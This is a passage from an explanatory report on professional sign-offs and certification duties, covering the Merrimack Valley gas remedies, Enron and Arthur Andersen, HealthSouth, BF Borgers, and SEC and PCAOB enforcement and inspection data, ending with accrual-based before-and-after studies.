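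NiSource began requiring seals on plans for complex projects, such as those that change the system's pressure or need a temporary bypass. It excluded routine jobs, arguing that sealing them all would take too long. The NTSB also asked the 34 states that still had an exemption to remove it for gas projects. It had first counted 31 such states.

Some other remedies depend less on a signer's attention. NiSource began installing automatic pressure-control equipment on its low-pressure systems, and the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to require protection that a single mistake could not defeat. Such equipment can work even if everyone who signed the plan missed the same thing.

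### Why cases cannot give a rate

Case reports are good evidence of how a failure developed. In both disasters, someone noticed the important fact before anyone was hurt. The technician asked about the second set of rods, and the construction leader wrote about the sensing lines. A list of signatures would not have shown that they raised these points. Both cases suggest that a signer should find out what the people below her have asked and what answers they got.

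But these reports cannot show how often a seal prevents an accident. Investigators usually start from a failure, and a mistake that an engineer catches before sealing rarely leaves a public record. The car park is an exception because Murphy wrote about it. The outcome can also influence how engineers are judged. Rechtien suspects that the horror of the Hyatt collapse affected how severely the court treated the engineers, although the court held that their discipline did not depend on the collapse.

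The NTSB's history of similar gas accidents has the same limitation. The agency's report describes seven it investigated between 1969 and 1992. Operator error caused three, and damage to equipment at or near regulator stations caused three. One, in El Paso in 1977, was nearly identical to Merrimack Valley. A seal could not have stopped the bulldozer that hit a regulator station in Iowa, but it might have helped in El Paso. To estimate the effect of a seal, a researcher would need to know how many similar projects went ahead with and without one, how many of each failed, and how else the companies differed.

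The same problem applies within Gillum's own firm. His associates had 60 or 70 projects under way at a time, and the disciplinary case covered only one. If none of the others failed, that may be because his associates usually checked their work, or because the buildings had enough spare strength to withstand errors in unchecked drawings.

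## Financial cases: Enron, HealthSouth and BF Borgers

Accounting scandals usually leave more records than building failures do, so investigators can often work out why a signer approved something false. The signer may not have looked at the work, may have looked but not understood it, may have known it was wrong, or may have been deceived. Heavier penalties might deter a signer who knows the work is wrong, but they do little to stop one who has been deceived.

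The energy company Enron supplies examples of all four. In 2000 it reported more than $100 billion in revenue and ranked seventh on the *Fortune* list of American companies. On 16 October 2001 it announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. In November it announced corrections to its accounts back to 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

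Enron's board had by then asked a committee of directors to investigate. Their *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes the deals behind these corrections. The committee's lawyers reviewed more than 430,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 65 people, but the committee could not compel anyone to talk, and several central figures declined. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, let the committee see only some of its working papers. An Andersen partner dismissed the report as "nothing more than a self-review", according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). That is a reasonable objection to how the directors divided blame between Enron's board and its auditor, although Winokur, who had chaired the board's finance committee, took no part in judging the board. It is weaker against their account of a partnership called Chewco, which is based on signed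 contracts and a bank transfer.

### Chewco and the 3% test

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron could leave JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership and agreed to buy CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Enron then needed a new partner to keep JEDI's debts off its balance sheet.

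Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, proposed a new entity, Chewco, to buy the share. He first planned to manage it himself, but lawyers told him that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper therefore managed it instead, because he reported to Fastow and was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply.

Chewco was a special purpose entity, a partnership or company created for one narrow task. Enron could treat such an entity as independent if an outside owner controlled it and had invested at least 3% of its capital. That 3% had to stay at risk throughout, so money the investor was guaranteed to get back did not count.

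At the end of 1997 Chewco had three sources of money:

- a $240 million loan from Barclays, which Enron guaranteed;
- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself;
- $11.5 million that Enron called equity, which is 3% of the total.

Enron had looked for outside investors and found none. Kopper put in about $125,000, and the remaining $11.4 million came from Barclays too. The parties worded the contracts so that Barclays could treat this money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity, which was not unusual at the time. But Barclays insisted that $6.6 million in cash go into reserve accounts pledged to its repayment, and JEDI wired the cash when the deal closed on 30 December.

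The reserve accounts meant that Chewco failed the test. Even if Barclays's money counted as equity, the bank could recover $6.6 million of it whatever happened to Chewco. That left $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3% of the capital. If Barclays's money did not count, the only equity was Kopper's $125,000, and he was an Enron employee. Enron therefore should have included Chewco in its accounts from the start, and JEDI with it, since JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco's. It finally did so in November 2001, with these results:

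| Year | Net income as first reported | Reduction from including Chewco and JEDI | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | $628 million |

The reductions come to $405 million over the four years. A similar error over another Fastow partnership, LJM1, removed a further $103 million.

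Powers and colleagues could not determine whether the mistake came from carelessness or self-interest. Enron had strong reason to get the structure right, and $6.6 million was a small sum for a company of its size. Kopper, who signed the contracts, certainly knew about the reserve accounts. He and a friend eventually received about $10.5 million on their $125,000 investment. Enron also had Kopper certify in writing that he was complying with its code of conduct. As with some sub-certifications, this assurance came from the person with the most to hide. The code restricted employees from holding interests in companies that did business with Enron. Kopper certified his compliance as late as September 2000, although the investigators found no sign that he had the required consent for his stakes.

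Andersen reviewed Chewco in 1997 and billed Enron $80,000 for the work. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that the firm had known $11.4 million came from a large bank and had accepted it as equity, but had not known about the cash collateral. An internal memo by Thomas Bauer, a partner on the account, supports his account of events. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that Bauer wrote the memo in November 2001, after the auditors first saw the documents, and described Enron's lawyers spending two days trying to play them down.

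Andersen knew in 1997 that JEDI had paid Chewco $16.6 million, which was the source of the collateral. The firm had traced the payments to JEDI's records and might well have found the reserve accounts if it had traced the money one step further.

### Why Andersen kept signing

Andersen had less excuse over Fastow's later partnerships, because it advised on the deals. In 1999 Enron's board let Fastow, by then chief financial officer, run two partnerships that did business with Enron, LJM1 and the larger LJM2. LJM2 invested in four entities called the Raptors, which Enron used to hedge its investments. Hedging normally means paying an outsider to bear any loss, but the Raptors could pay mainly out of Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Powers and colleagues believed that Enron's hedging deals with Fastow's partnerships inflated its earnings by almost $1 billion between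 mid-2000 and September 2001. Andersen charged over $1 million for its work on the Raptors.

The engagement partner was David Duncan (not the Hyatt engineer Daniel Duncan). The SEC alleged in its *Complaint* (2008) that he had been reckless in signing clean opinions for 1998, 1999 and 2000. His team had assessed the client quite accurately, classifying Enron as "maximum risk" every year, and Duncan reviewed questionnaires that recorded highly aggressive accounting and too much emphasis on earnings targets. Audit rules required him to respond with more evidence and more scepticism, and the SEC alleged that he did not.

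One example was a type of deal Enron called a prepay. A bank in effect lent Enron money, but the parties disguised the loan as a commodities trade so that Enron could report the money as cash flow from operations instead of from borrowing. Enron raised over $5 billion this way between 1997 and September 2001. Andersen had told Enron that the accounting was acceptable only if the three parties to each deal were independent of one another. According to the SEC, the audit team then relied on managers' unverified assurances that the parties were independent.

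During the audit for 2000, Duncan pushed for better disclosure by offering Enron's managers wording that another Andersen client used, which would have revealed the prepays and their size. The managers refused, and Duncan signed anyway without telling the audit committee about the disagreement. The SEC argued that he should have insisted, then gone to the committee, and finally qualified his opinion.

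The SEC also thought Duncan should have questioned the Raptors. LJM2 put $30 million into each one as the outside investor and soon received about $41 million back from each. In three cases, it was paid because Enron had bought an option on its own shares and then settled it early, before any hedging began. The outside money was then gone, as most of it was at Chewco. Fastow had hidden the side agreements behind these payments, but the SEC believed the payments made so little commercial sense that they should have made Duncan suspicious. Duncan settled in January 2008 without admitting or denying the allegations, CFO magazine reported, so no court tested them. He also accepted a permanent ban on practising as an accountant before the SEC.

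### The February 2001 meeting

Andersen's partners met in early February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he was earning from his partnership, according to Fox News (2015). They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. They decided the firm could manage the risks and kept Enron.

About a week later, Duncan told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosure about related parties and would give a clean opinion. Powers and colleagues criticise Andersen for not passing on the serious reservations its partners had expressed to one another. Duncan signed the opinion on 23 February. The directors had approved Fastow's conflict of interest, but they could not know that it was one reason their auditor had just debated whether to resign.

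Enron's proxy statement for 2001 gave Andersen's fees for the previous year as $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, a total of about $1 million a week. Andersen had also billed $5.7 million over several years for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals alone. According to *CFO*, Berardino replied that Enron paid a fraction of 1% of the firm's fees. That was a fair measure of Enron's importance to Andersen as a whole, which could have survived losing the client. The figure is much less relevant to the partners who worked on the account. Duncan had led it since 1997, and Enron probably mattered far more to his career than to Andersen's revenue.

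### The objector and the second signature

Carl Bass belonged to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions. From 1999 he objected to several of Enron's practices, including the Raptors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with the video-rental chain Blockbuster. Enron's executives complained about him, and an Andersen executive wrote in notes quoted by Fox News, "Client sees need to replace Carl". Andersen reassigned him in 2001.

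Andersen let partners on an account override the group's advice, so Bass could object to an opinion but could not stop it. Michael Lowther, the concurring review partner, had the power to stop one, in a role similar to that of today's engagement quality reviewer. The SEC found that he had instead agreed with the team's faulty conclusions and authorised the clean reports.

Years later the Texas accountancy board stripped Bass and Bauer of their licences for violating professional standards in their audits. Both contested the decision and were still in dispute with the board almost ten years after Enron's collapse, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*. CBS News reported that one former accounting professor told the Associated Press that Bass deserved a medal. If the board was right, it was defensible to hold a dissenting accountant to the standards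 in his own work. But the case probably also taught other accountants that someone who objects can lose his post and later his licence.

### The conviction and its reversal

The criminal case against Andersen concerned the shredding of documents, and no court convicted the firm over its audit opinions. A summary of the indictment published by the SEC Historical Society (2002) describes the "wholesale destruction" of Enron files in Houston in October 2001, after Enron told the firm about the SEC's inquiry. Prosecutors alleged that partners in London and Chicago had joined in.

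A Houston jury found Arthur Andersen guilty of obstructing justice in June 2002. The firm gave up auditing US public companies by the end of August, and most of its 28,000 American staff left for other firms. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and without linking the shredding to any particular official proceeding. Prosecutors did not try the firm again.

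The ruling depended on the degree of fault, as *Hochfelder* had in 1976, and it came three years too late to save the firm. It did not clear the audits, because they were never on trial. The audit partners answered for the audits in the SEC's civil cases, which lasted until 2008.

### Enron's officers and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron's senior officers signed its annual reports, but none of them gave a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, because Enron filed its last annual report in April 2001 and the Act did not become law until July 2002. Prosecutors still won convictions under older fraud laws. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, pleaded guilty in 2004, and in 2006 a jury convicted Kenneth Lay, the chairman, and Jeffrey Skilling, briefly the chief executive. Lay died before sentencing, so the court set his conviction aside.

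The older law did not require top officers to state personally that they had checked the company's controls. Enron's board had allowed Fastow's conflict of interest on condition that the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer approved every deal with his partnerships. Powers and colleagues found that both men interpreted this job very narrowly, and that no one in management accepted primary responsibility for overseeing the deals. Skilling described his part in the oversight as minimal. Under the later rules, he would have had to certify that he had evaluated the company's controls, which would have made it harder to claim so small a role, although the other certifying officer would have been Fastow.

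Congress began work on a response in early 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Enron* compares three proposals pending in late June: a bill the House had passed, a Senate committee's bill, and the SEC's plan for a new body to oversee auditors. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, announced that it had disguised $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investment. Two days later the SEC ordered the top officers of nearly 950 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. The Senate approved the final Act by 99 votes to 0 and the House by 423 to 3, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

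The Sarbanes-Oxley Act responded to Enron and WorldCom in different ways. It created an audit regulator, limited the other services that auditors could provide to audit clients, and required audit partners to rotate, to address the kind of relationship Andersen had with Enron. Its requirement that officers certify financial reports was aimed at executives who claimed not to know what was in their companies' accounts.

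### HealthSouth and the new certificate

That aim was soon tested at HealthSouth, a rehabilitation company in Birmingham, Alabama, that Richard Scrushy had founded and run as chief executive. From 1996 its finance staff invented profits and assets that eventually reached $2.6 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge Orders Ex-HealthSouth Exec. to Pony Up $2.87B*. Each quarter they compared the real results with what analysts expected and filled the gap with false entries. They kept many entries below $5,000 because they had learned that the auditors, Ernst & Young, seldom examined items that small.

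When the SEC sued HealthSouth and Scrushy in March 2003, it alleged that senior officers had told him in mid-2002 that they were worried about signing the new certificate, and that he had agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings in future. Scrushy and the finance chief, Weston Smith, still had to swear to the figures already published, and both did so in August 2002. Smith went to prosecutors the following year and pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. All five men who had served as HealthSouth's chief financial officer pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. In all, 15 former executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted another, according to Medical Device Daily.

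Scrushy went on trial in January 2005. His lawyers argued that the finance officers had run the fraud and hidden it from him, and were now blaming him in exchange for lighter sentences. Prosecutors had secret recordings made by one of those officers but no document in which Scrushy ordered a false entry, so their case depended heavily on the testimony of people who admitted lying. Scrushy did not testify. On 28 June the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

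The knowledge requirement in section 906 made this defence possible. Prosecutors had to prove that Scrushy knew about the fraud, as they would have in an ordinary fraud case, and his signature did not help them. The controls he was responsible for were plainly useless against fraud by his own finance department, but section 906 does not cover controls.

Three months earlier, a New York jury had rejected a similar defence from WorldCom's former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who also blamed his finance chief and claimed not to have known about the false entries. He received 25 years in prison, though he had never signed a certificate under the Act. The two trials had different evidence, judges and juries, so comparing them proves little about the statute, but it suggests that what jurors believed the chief executive knew mattered more than whether he had certified.

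Scrushy lost in the civil courts. Shareholders had sued on HealthSouth's behalf in August 2002, and Judge Allwin Horn heard the case without a jury in 2009. This time Scrushy testified that he had been unaware of the fraud, but several former executives testified that he had known. Horn ordered him to pay $2,876,103,000. He recorded his "firm and confident conclusion" that Scrushy had known of the fraud and taken part, according to Legal Newsline. The Alabama Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in an opinion by Justice Woodall.

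A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so Horn's finding does not contradict the jury's verdict. Horn expressed more confidence than that standard required, though, and he had heard Scrushy answer questions. Scrushy has always maintained his innocence and warned that the ruling would harm business in Alabama, according to Fox Business' *Scrushy*.

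The amount awarded was partly symbolic. Scrushy had earned more than $226 million between the start of the fraud and his departure, according to a shareholders' lawyer quoted in Claims Journal (2009), and his own lawyer said the award was more than he could ever have. The shareholders won under ordinary company law, mainly on the duties that a chief executive owes his company, so their claims did not depend on the certificate that Congress had created.

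### BF Borgers: opinions without audits

Andersen's staff did a great deal of auditing at Enron, though it ended badly. BF Borgers, a small Colorado audit firm, often signed audit opinions after doing very little audit work. On 3 May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with deliberate and systemic failures to meet audit standards between January 2021 and June 2023.

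The firm's work appeared in more than 1,500 filings by 369 clients during that period. The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings relied on audits or quarterly reviews that broke the rules. In more than 500 of them, the firm falsely stated in its audit report that it had followed the regulator's standards.

At Borgers's direction, staff copied the working papers from a client's previous audit and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never happened. They also falsely recorded that Borgers had reviewed the work as partner in charge and that a second reviewer had approved it. On paper, the firm had met most of the requirements for a public company audit, and an outsider who checked only for the right documents and initials would have found them.

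Borgers was the firm's sole audit partner, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024). More than 1,500 filings in 30 months is over two for every working day, which is more than anyone could supervise. In principle, the public could have seen this by counting the firm's Form AP filings, which would have shown one man leading an impossible number of audits.

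The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it, with immediate effect, so hundreds of companies had to look for a new auditor. The SEC did not accuse those companies of false accounts when it announced the settlement. Some of the accounts may have been accurate, but the companies' investors had paid for an independent check that did not take place.

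### Sorting the failures

The table shows where each signer fits best and why the classification is open to doubt.

| Signer | Closest description | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen, on Chewco | Others deceived it | It knew about the payment that funded the collateral |
| Duncan, on Enron's prepays | Knew of the problem and signed anyway | The SEC alleged recklessness, and he admitted nothing |
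| Enron's directors, on the Raptors | Could not understand | They could have hired their own advisers |
| Fastow, on Enron's annual reports | Knew and signed anyway | None; he pleaded guilty |
| HealthSouth's finance chiefs | Knew and signed anyway | None; all five pleaded guilty |
| Scrushy | Knew and signed anyway, according to the civil judge | A jury acquitted him |
| Ernst & Young, on HealthSouth | Others deceived it | The staff could predict what it would check |
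| Borgers | Did not look | He knew that he had not looked |

Enron's directors are the clearest example of signers who could not understand what they signed for. US rules require a majority of a company's board to sign its annual report, and Enron's board also approved three of the four Raptor deals. Powers and colleagues concluded that many directors did not understand these deals. Managers told the finance committee that Andersen was "comfortable" with the first deal, which seems to have reassured the committee. Relying on an expert is sensible when the expert has no stake in the answer, but Andersen was charging for its advice on the same deals.

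When Borgers signed an audit report, he claimed both that the client's accounts were fair and that his firm had carried out a proper audit. He mostly did not know whether the first claim was true, but he knew the second was false. The second is also much easier to disprove, because an investigator can show that a planning meeting never took place without judging the client's accounts.

Duncan's case is less clear. He knew that Enron was a dangerous client, that its managers had rejected the disclosure he wanted, and that his partners had discussed dropping the client. This does not show that he knew the accounts were false, and he may have persuaded himself that each deal was just within the rules. The penalty for knowingly making false statements is least likely to apply to someone in that position. Reporting the rejected disclosure to the audit committee would have helped more. Auditing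 standards already required this, but Duncan did not do it, and the committee did not know there was anything to ask him about.

A signer who is being deceived needs evidence that the deceivers do not control. At HealthSouth, false entries recorded about $300 million of cash that did not exist. A confirmation sent directly from the company's banks to the auditor could have exposed that part of the fraud, no matter how many of the finance staff were lying.

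## Enforcement records: how often signers are held to account

The public knows about HealthSouth, Enron and BF Borgers because someone exposed them and a regulator or prosecutor then acted. Like the engineering disasters, these cases don't show how often a bad sign-off goes unpunished. Regulators publish the penalties they impose, but almost nobody measures how often breaches occur. Auditors come closest to having such a measure, because the PCAOB inspects some of their work every year whether or not anything has gone wrong.

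### Officers who certified false reports

*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) is the first study of how the SEC enforces the officer's certification. It examines the court and administrative proceedings in which the SEC alleged a breach of Rule 13a-14, which requires the certificate. For these proceedings, it looks at whether the certification claim stood alone, what degree of fault the SEC alleged and how large the company was.

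*Unflexed Muscle*, the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and chief financial officers between 2020 and 2024. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal 2024. If the certification cases were spread evenly over the five years, they made up less than 1% of all actions in those two fiscal years.

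That comparison needs care because the totals include insider trading, dishonest investment advisers and "follow-on" proceedings against people whom a court has already convicted or enjoined. A small share could just mean that the SEC has a lot of other work. The number of certificates may be a better basis for comparison. If 5,000 companies each file four reports a year and two officers certify each report, the officers sign 40,000 section 302 certificates annually, or 200,000 in five years. Most of those are presumably true, and one case can cover several certificates, but an officer's chance of being sued still appears small.

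In more than 20 years, the SEC has never brought a standalone case over a negligent certification, and it has apparently brought only one over a knowingly false certification. It nearly always adds the certification claim to a charge of fraud or of aiding and abetting fraud. The officers it names mostly run very small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg describe enforcement against officers of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent".

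This pattern goes back to the certificate's first five years. Zito reviewed the SEC's cases from that period and found the agency reluctant to use section 302 without an underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. The law does not explain this reluctance, at least in the western states, because the Ninth Circuit held in *SEC v. Jensen* that the SEC can sue over a false certificate.

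The SEC has settled many certification claims as negligence, but it charges fraud if the officer fights the case. The certificate therefore gives a defendant a milder charge to settle, and the payments can be modest. According to Posner, after disclosure failures at Kiromic, a Texas drug developer, the former chief executive agreed to pay $125,000 and the former finance chief $20,000. The company had reported itself and paid no penalty.

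The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to 30 September 2026, 40% fewer than in fiscal 2024. Two-thirds of the standalone cases charged at least one individual. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that the number of actions is not the most informative measure of the programme. That is fair, but he did not offer a better measure for certificates.

There seems to be no published count of prosecutions under section 906. One would be hard to compile, because federal case statistics usually classify a prosecution by its lead charge, and prosecutors tend to add section 906 to older fraud offences. Scrushy's indictment, for example, included three section 906 counts among dozens of charges, and they did not make the case easier to prosecute. White-collar prosecutions as a whole are falling. The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud*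 (2026) reports that federal prosecutors brought 2,008 white-collar cases in the six months to March, which puts them on course for half the level of 20 years ago.

### What inspectors find in audits

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest US audit firms. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, as reported by Ho and Flook (2026) in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

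| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |

The PCAOB found problems in 39% of audits across all the firms it inspected in 2024, down from nearly half the year before (Bloomberg Law, *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*, 2025). Its inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

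The table covers the deficiencies the PCAOB lists in Part I.A of its reports, where inspectors believed the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one at a consumer-goods company. Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of the company's units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. In the invented toolmaker example, the equivalent would be a team that checked too few invoices to rule out a material error.

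Such a finding does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's file and whatever the company has published, but not its managers or its books. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counted one restatement connected with the 312 audits inspected at the six firms, 39 of which were deficient. Most of those who signed with too little evidence have faced no restatement, either because the figures turned out to be right or because nobody has yet found the mistake.

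The percentages also aren't estimates for all of a firm's audits. Of the 64 Deloitte audits the PCAOB inspected, it chose 48 because they looked risky, 12 at random, and four for a team that studies particular topics. Inspectors read only selected parts of each audit, usually the difficult ones. Choosing risky audits pushes the rate above what a random sample would give, but skipping parts of each audit pushes it down, so the published figure could be too high or too low.

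All of Deloitte's deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the risk-based group, so none of the 24 randomly selected audits were deficient. But 24 is a small sample. Even if inspectors would have faulted 12% of all Deloitte's audits, the chance of drawing 24 clean ones would be 0.88^24, or slightly under 5%.

### Better audits or a softer regulator

The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and then to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that audits probably did not improve so fast. Extending the earlier trend would have given 14% to 17% instead of 8%. The post puts the odds of the last drop happening by chance at one in 14,000, a calculation that Claude performed and the author checked. The calculation rules out chance only if the PCAOB picked its audits in much the same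 way in both years, and the PCAOB warns that its mix of audits changes from year to year.

He suspects that the firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings that the inspection staff had proposed. The evidence is circumstantial. All four reports had the same date a year earlier, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's are dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. He concedes that he is speculating about a confidential process. EY credits its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

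The timing suggests that both explanations may be partly true. These inspections covered accounts for financial years that mostly ended in 2024, so the firms probably did much of the work before the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Her successors could have softened the findings, but they could not have changed the quality of most of the audits. The draft reports, and any objections the firms made to them, would settle the question. They are confidential by law, though a company's audit committee can ask its own auditor to show them.

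### Penalties for individual auditors

Firms normally respond to a deficiency by doing more work on the audit or changing their procedures. The PCAOB may pursue disciplinary action if a firm doesn't respond properly, but it disciplines few individuals. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counted 12 individuals in audit-related cases in 2025, down from 25 in 2024. The count does not separate engagement partners from other staff.

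Eleven of the 12 individuals paid a fine, with a median of $29,000 and a maximum of $75,000. Being barred from auditing public companies probably hurt more. The PCAOB barred three of them permanently and eight temporarily, and temporary bars averaged 2.8 years. Fines totaled $17.2 million for firms and $375,000 for individuals. Older cases were more lenient, since at least half of the 340 individuals in audit cases since 2002 paid no fine.

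The number of cases depends heavily on who is in charge. The PCAOB completed 33 audit-related cases in 2025, 28 of them by the day Williams left. *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (Forman and Karageorge, 2026) found that the SEC brought only two cases against auditors that year, compared with an average of about 13 a year in 2022–2024.

The PCAOB still has its powers. In September 2026 a federal court ruled in its favor in a challenge that arose from disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

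### Engineers

There seems to be no national count of engineers disciplined for sealing work they did not supervise. State boards publish many of their cases as individual orders, so even a typical penalty is hard to establish. Penalties in the cases described earlier range from Thomas Reilly's $1,000 fine and year of probation to the revocations after the Hyatt collapse, but those cases reached a court because someone appealed, and most disciplined engineers probably don't appeal. California's statute lets its board reprove an engineer, suspend the licence for up to two years or revoke it.

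The *Default Decision and Order* of the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists concerns Brian Esgate, who was in charge of engineering at a firm whose president had no licence. A house-builder hired the firm in 2005 to plan the Walnut Estates development. The board found that Esgate had submitted grossly incomplete plans, had not adequately supervised the design and so had not been in responsible charge. He did not respond to the accusation, and the board decided the case without a hearing. It found grounds to revoke his licence and put its costs at $5,840.

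As in the SEC's cases against officers, poor supervision was one of several charges, along with negligence, incompetence and missing records. The client stopped the work in 2006, sued in 2008 and settled in 2009 for $175,000, which an insurer paid, but the board did not file its accusation until June 2012. California engineers must report a settlement of $50,000 or more within 90 days, and the board also charged Esgate with failing to report this one in time.

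A board that depends on lawsuits and complaints will mostly hear about sealed work that cost somebody money, as Esgate's did, or angered another professional, as Bruce Bird's did.

### Does the duty deter, or does nobody enforce it?

The low number of cases could mean that officers take more care when they know they must sign, and that few certifications are false. It could also mean that many are false and the SEC does not pursue them. Some of the other evidence does not fit both explanations.

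The evidence suggests that the SEC does little to hold negligent officers to account. US companies restate their accounts hundreds of times in a typical year. A restatement doesn't prove that the officers were careless, but it is very hard to believe that none of them was in two decades. The SEC's own settlements also show that it has come across officers it considered negligent. It has therefore chosen never to take one to court on the certificate alone, as Steinberg and Steinberg conclude. The choice may be defensible, because a case against a careless officer uses staff who could be pursuing fraud. But it means that the SEC seldom brings a case solely because an officer failed to read carefully before signing.

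Steinberg and Steinberg's argument is weaker for officers who knowingly certify a false report. Such an officer has usually committed fraud as well, and even a zealous regulator would charge the fraud and add the false certification as a further charge. We should therefore expect a lack of cases brought on certification alone.

The concentration on small companies is also ambiguous, because large companies may have better controls or better lawyers. One could test this by comparing how often the SEC charges officers of large and small companies after restatements of similar severity. If it charges officers of large companies far less often, better controls don't explain the difference.

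Changes in auditors' behaviour can't have caused the sudden drop in cases against them in the second half of 2025, because those cases concerned audits done well before. The number of sanctions in a given year mainly reflects how many cases the regulator chooses to finish, so it is a poor guide to how well auditors are behaving.

To find out whether the duties deter breaches, researchers would need a measure of breaches that does not depend on enforcement. If penalties deter, the cuts at the SEC and the PCAOB should lead to more breaches over the next few years. Restatements are an imperfect measure because regulators' questions prompt some of them, so fewer questions could mean fewer restatements even as the accounts get worse. Figures on investigations that the SEC and the PCAOB opened and then dropped would also help show whether the regulators looked and found nothing or did not look.

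Random checks would be better than either. The PCAOB already makes some, but far too few. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the deficiency rate from 5% to 10%, it would need to inspect over 400 randomly chosen audits in each year compared and apply the same standard each time. An engineering board could likewise draw sealed projects at random and ask the engineers who signed them California's questions about engineering decisions. City building departments already hold many of the drawings, so the checks would mainly take examiners' time.

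## Before-and-after studies of signing rules

Researchers have tried to measure the effects of signing rules without relying on enforcement records, by comparing companies' accounts or share prices before and after a rule took effect. But other things change over the same period. If British accounts improve in the year that audit partners start to sign, a stronger economy may be part of the reason. The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at similar companies that the rule did not cover. Suppose a measure of bad accounting falls from 10 to 6 in Britain, where the rule applies, and from 9 to 8 in the United States, where it does not. The estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 3, assuming Britain would otherwise have followed the American trend.

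### Abnormal accruals

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so many of these studies use abnormal accruals as a stand-in. Accruals are the difference between the profit a company records in a period and the cash its operations bring in. When the invented toolmaker ships mowers on credit in December, it records the profit at once and collects the money in February. Accruals are normal, but they depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and a manager can often raise reported profit by changing an estimate.

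The standard method, the modified Jones model, tries to separate ordinary accruals from suspicious ones. A researcher takes the companies in one industry in one year and fits an equation:

accruals = a + b × (growth in sales − growth in unpaid customer bills) + c × plant and equipment + residual

The equation measures each item relative to the company's assets and predicts the accruals a company would normally have, given its sales and equipment. The residual is the abnormal part of its accruals. Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, took each company's residual and subtracted that of the company in the same industry with the closest return on assets, to compare companies of similar profitability. They then ignored the sign of the difference, since managers can also distort accounts by understating profit.

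Suppose the toolmaker has assets of $500 million and accruals of $30 million, or 6% of assets. If the equation predicts 4% and the matched company's residual is 0.5%, the toolmaker's abnormal accruals are 1.5% of assets, or $7.5 million.

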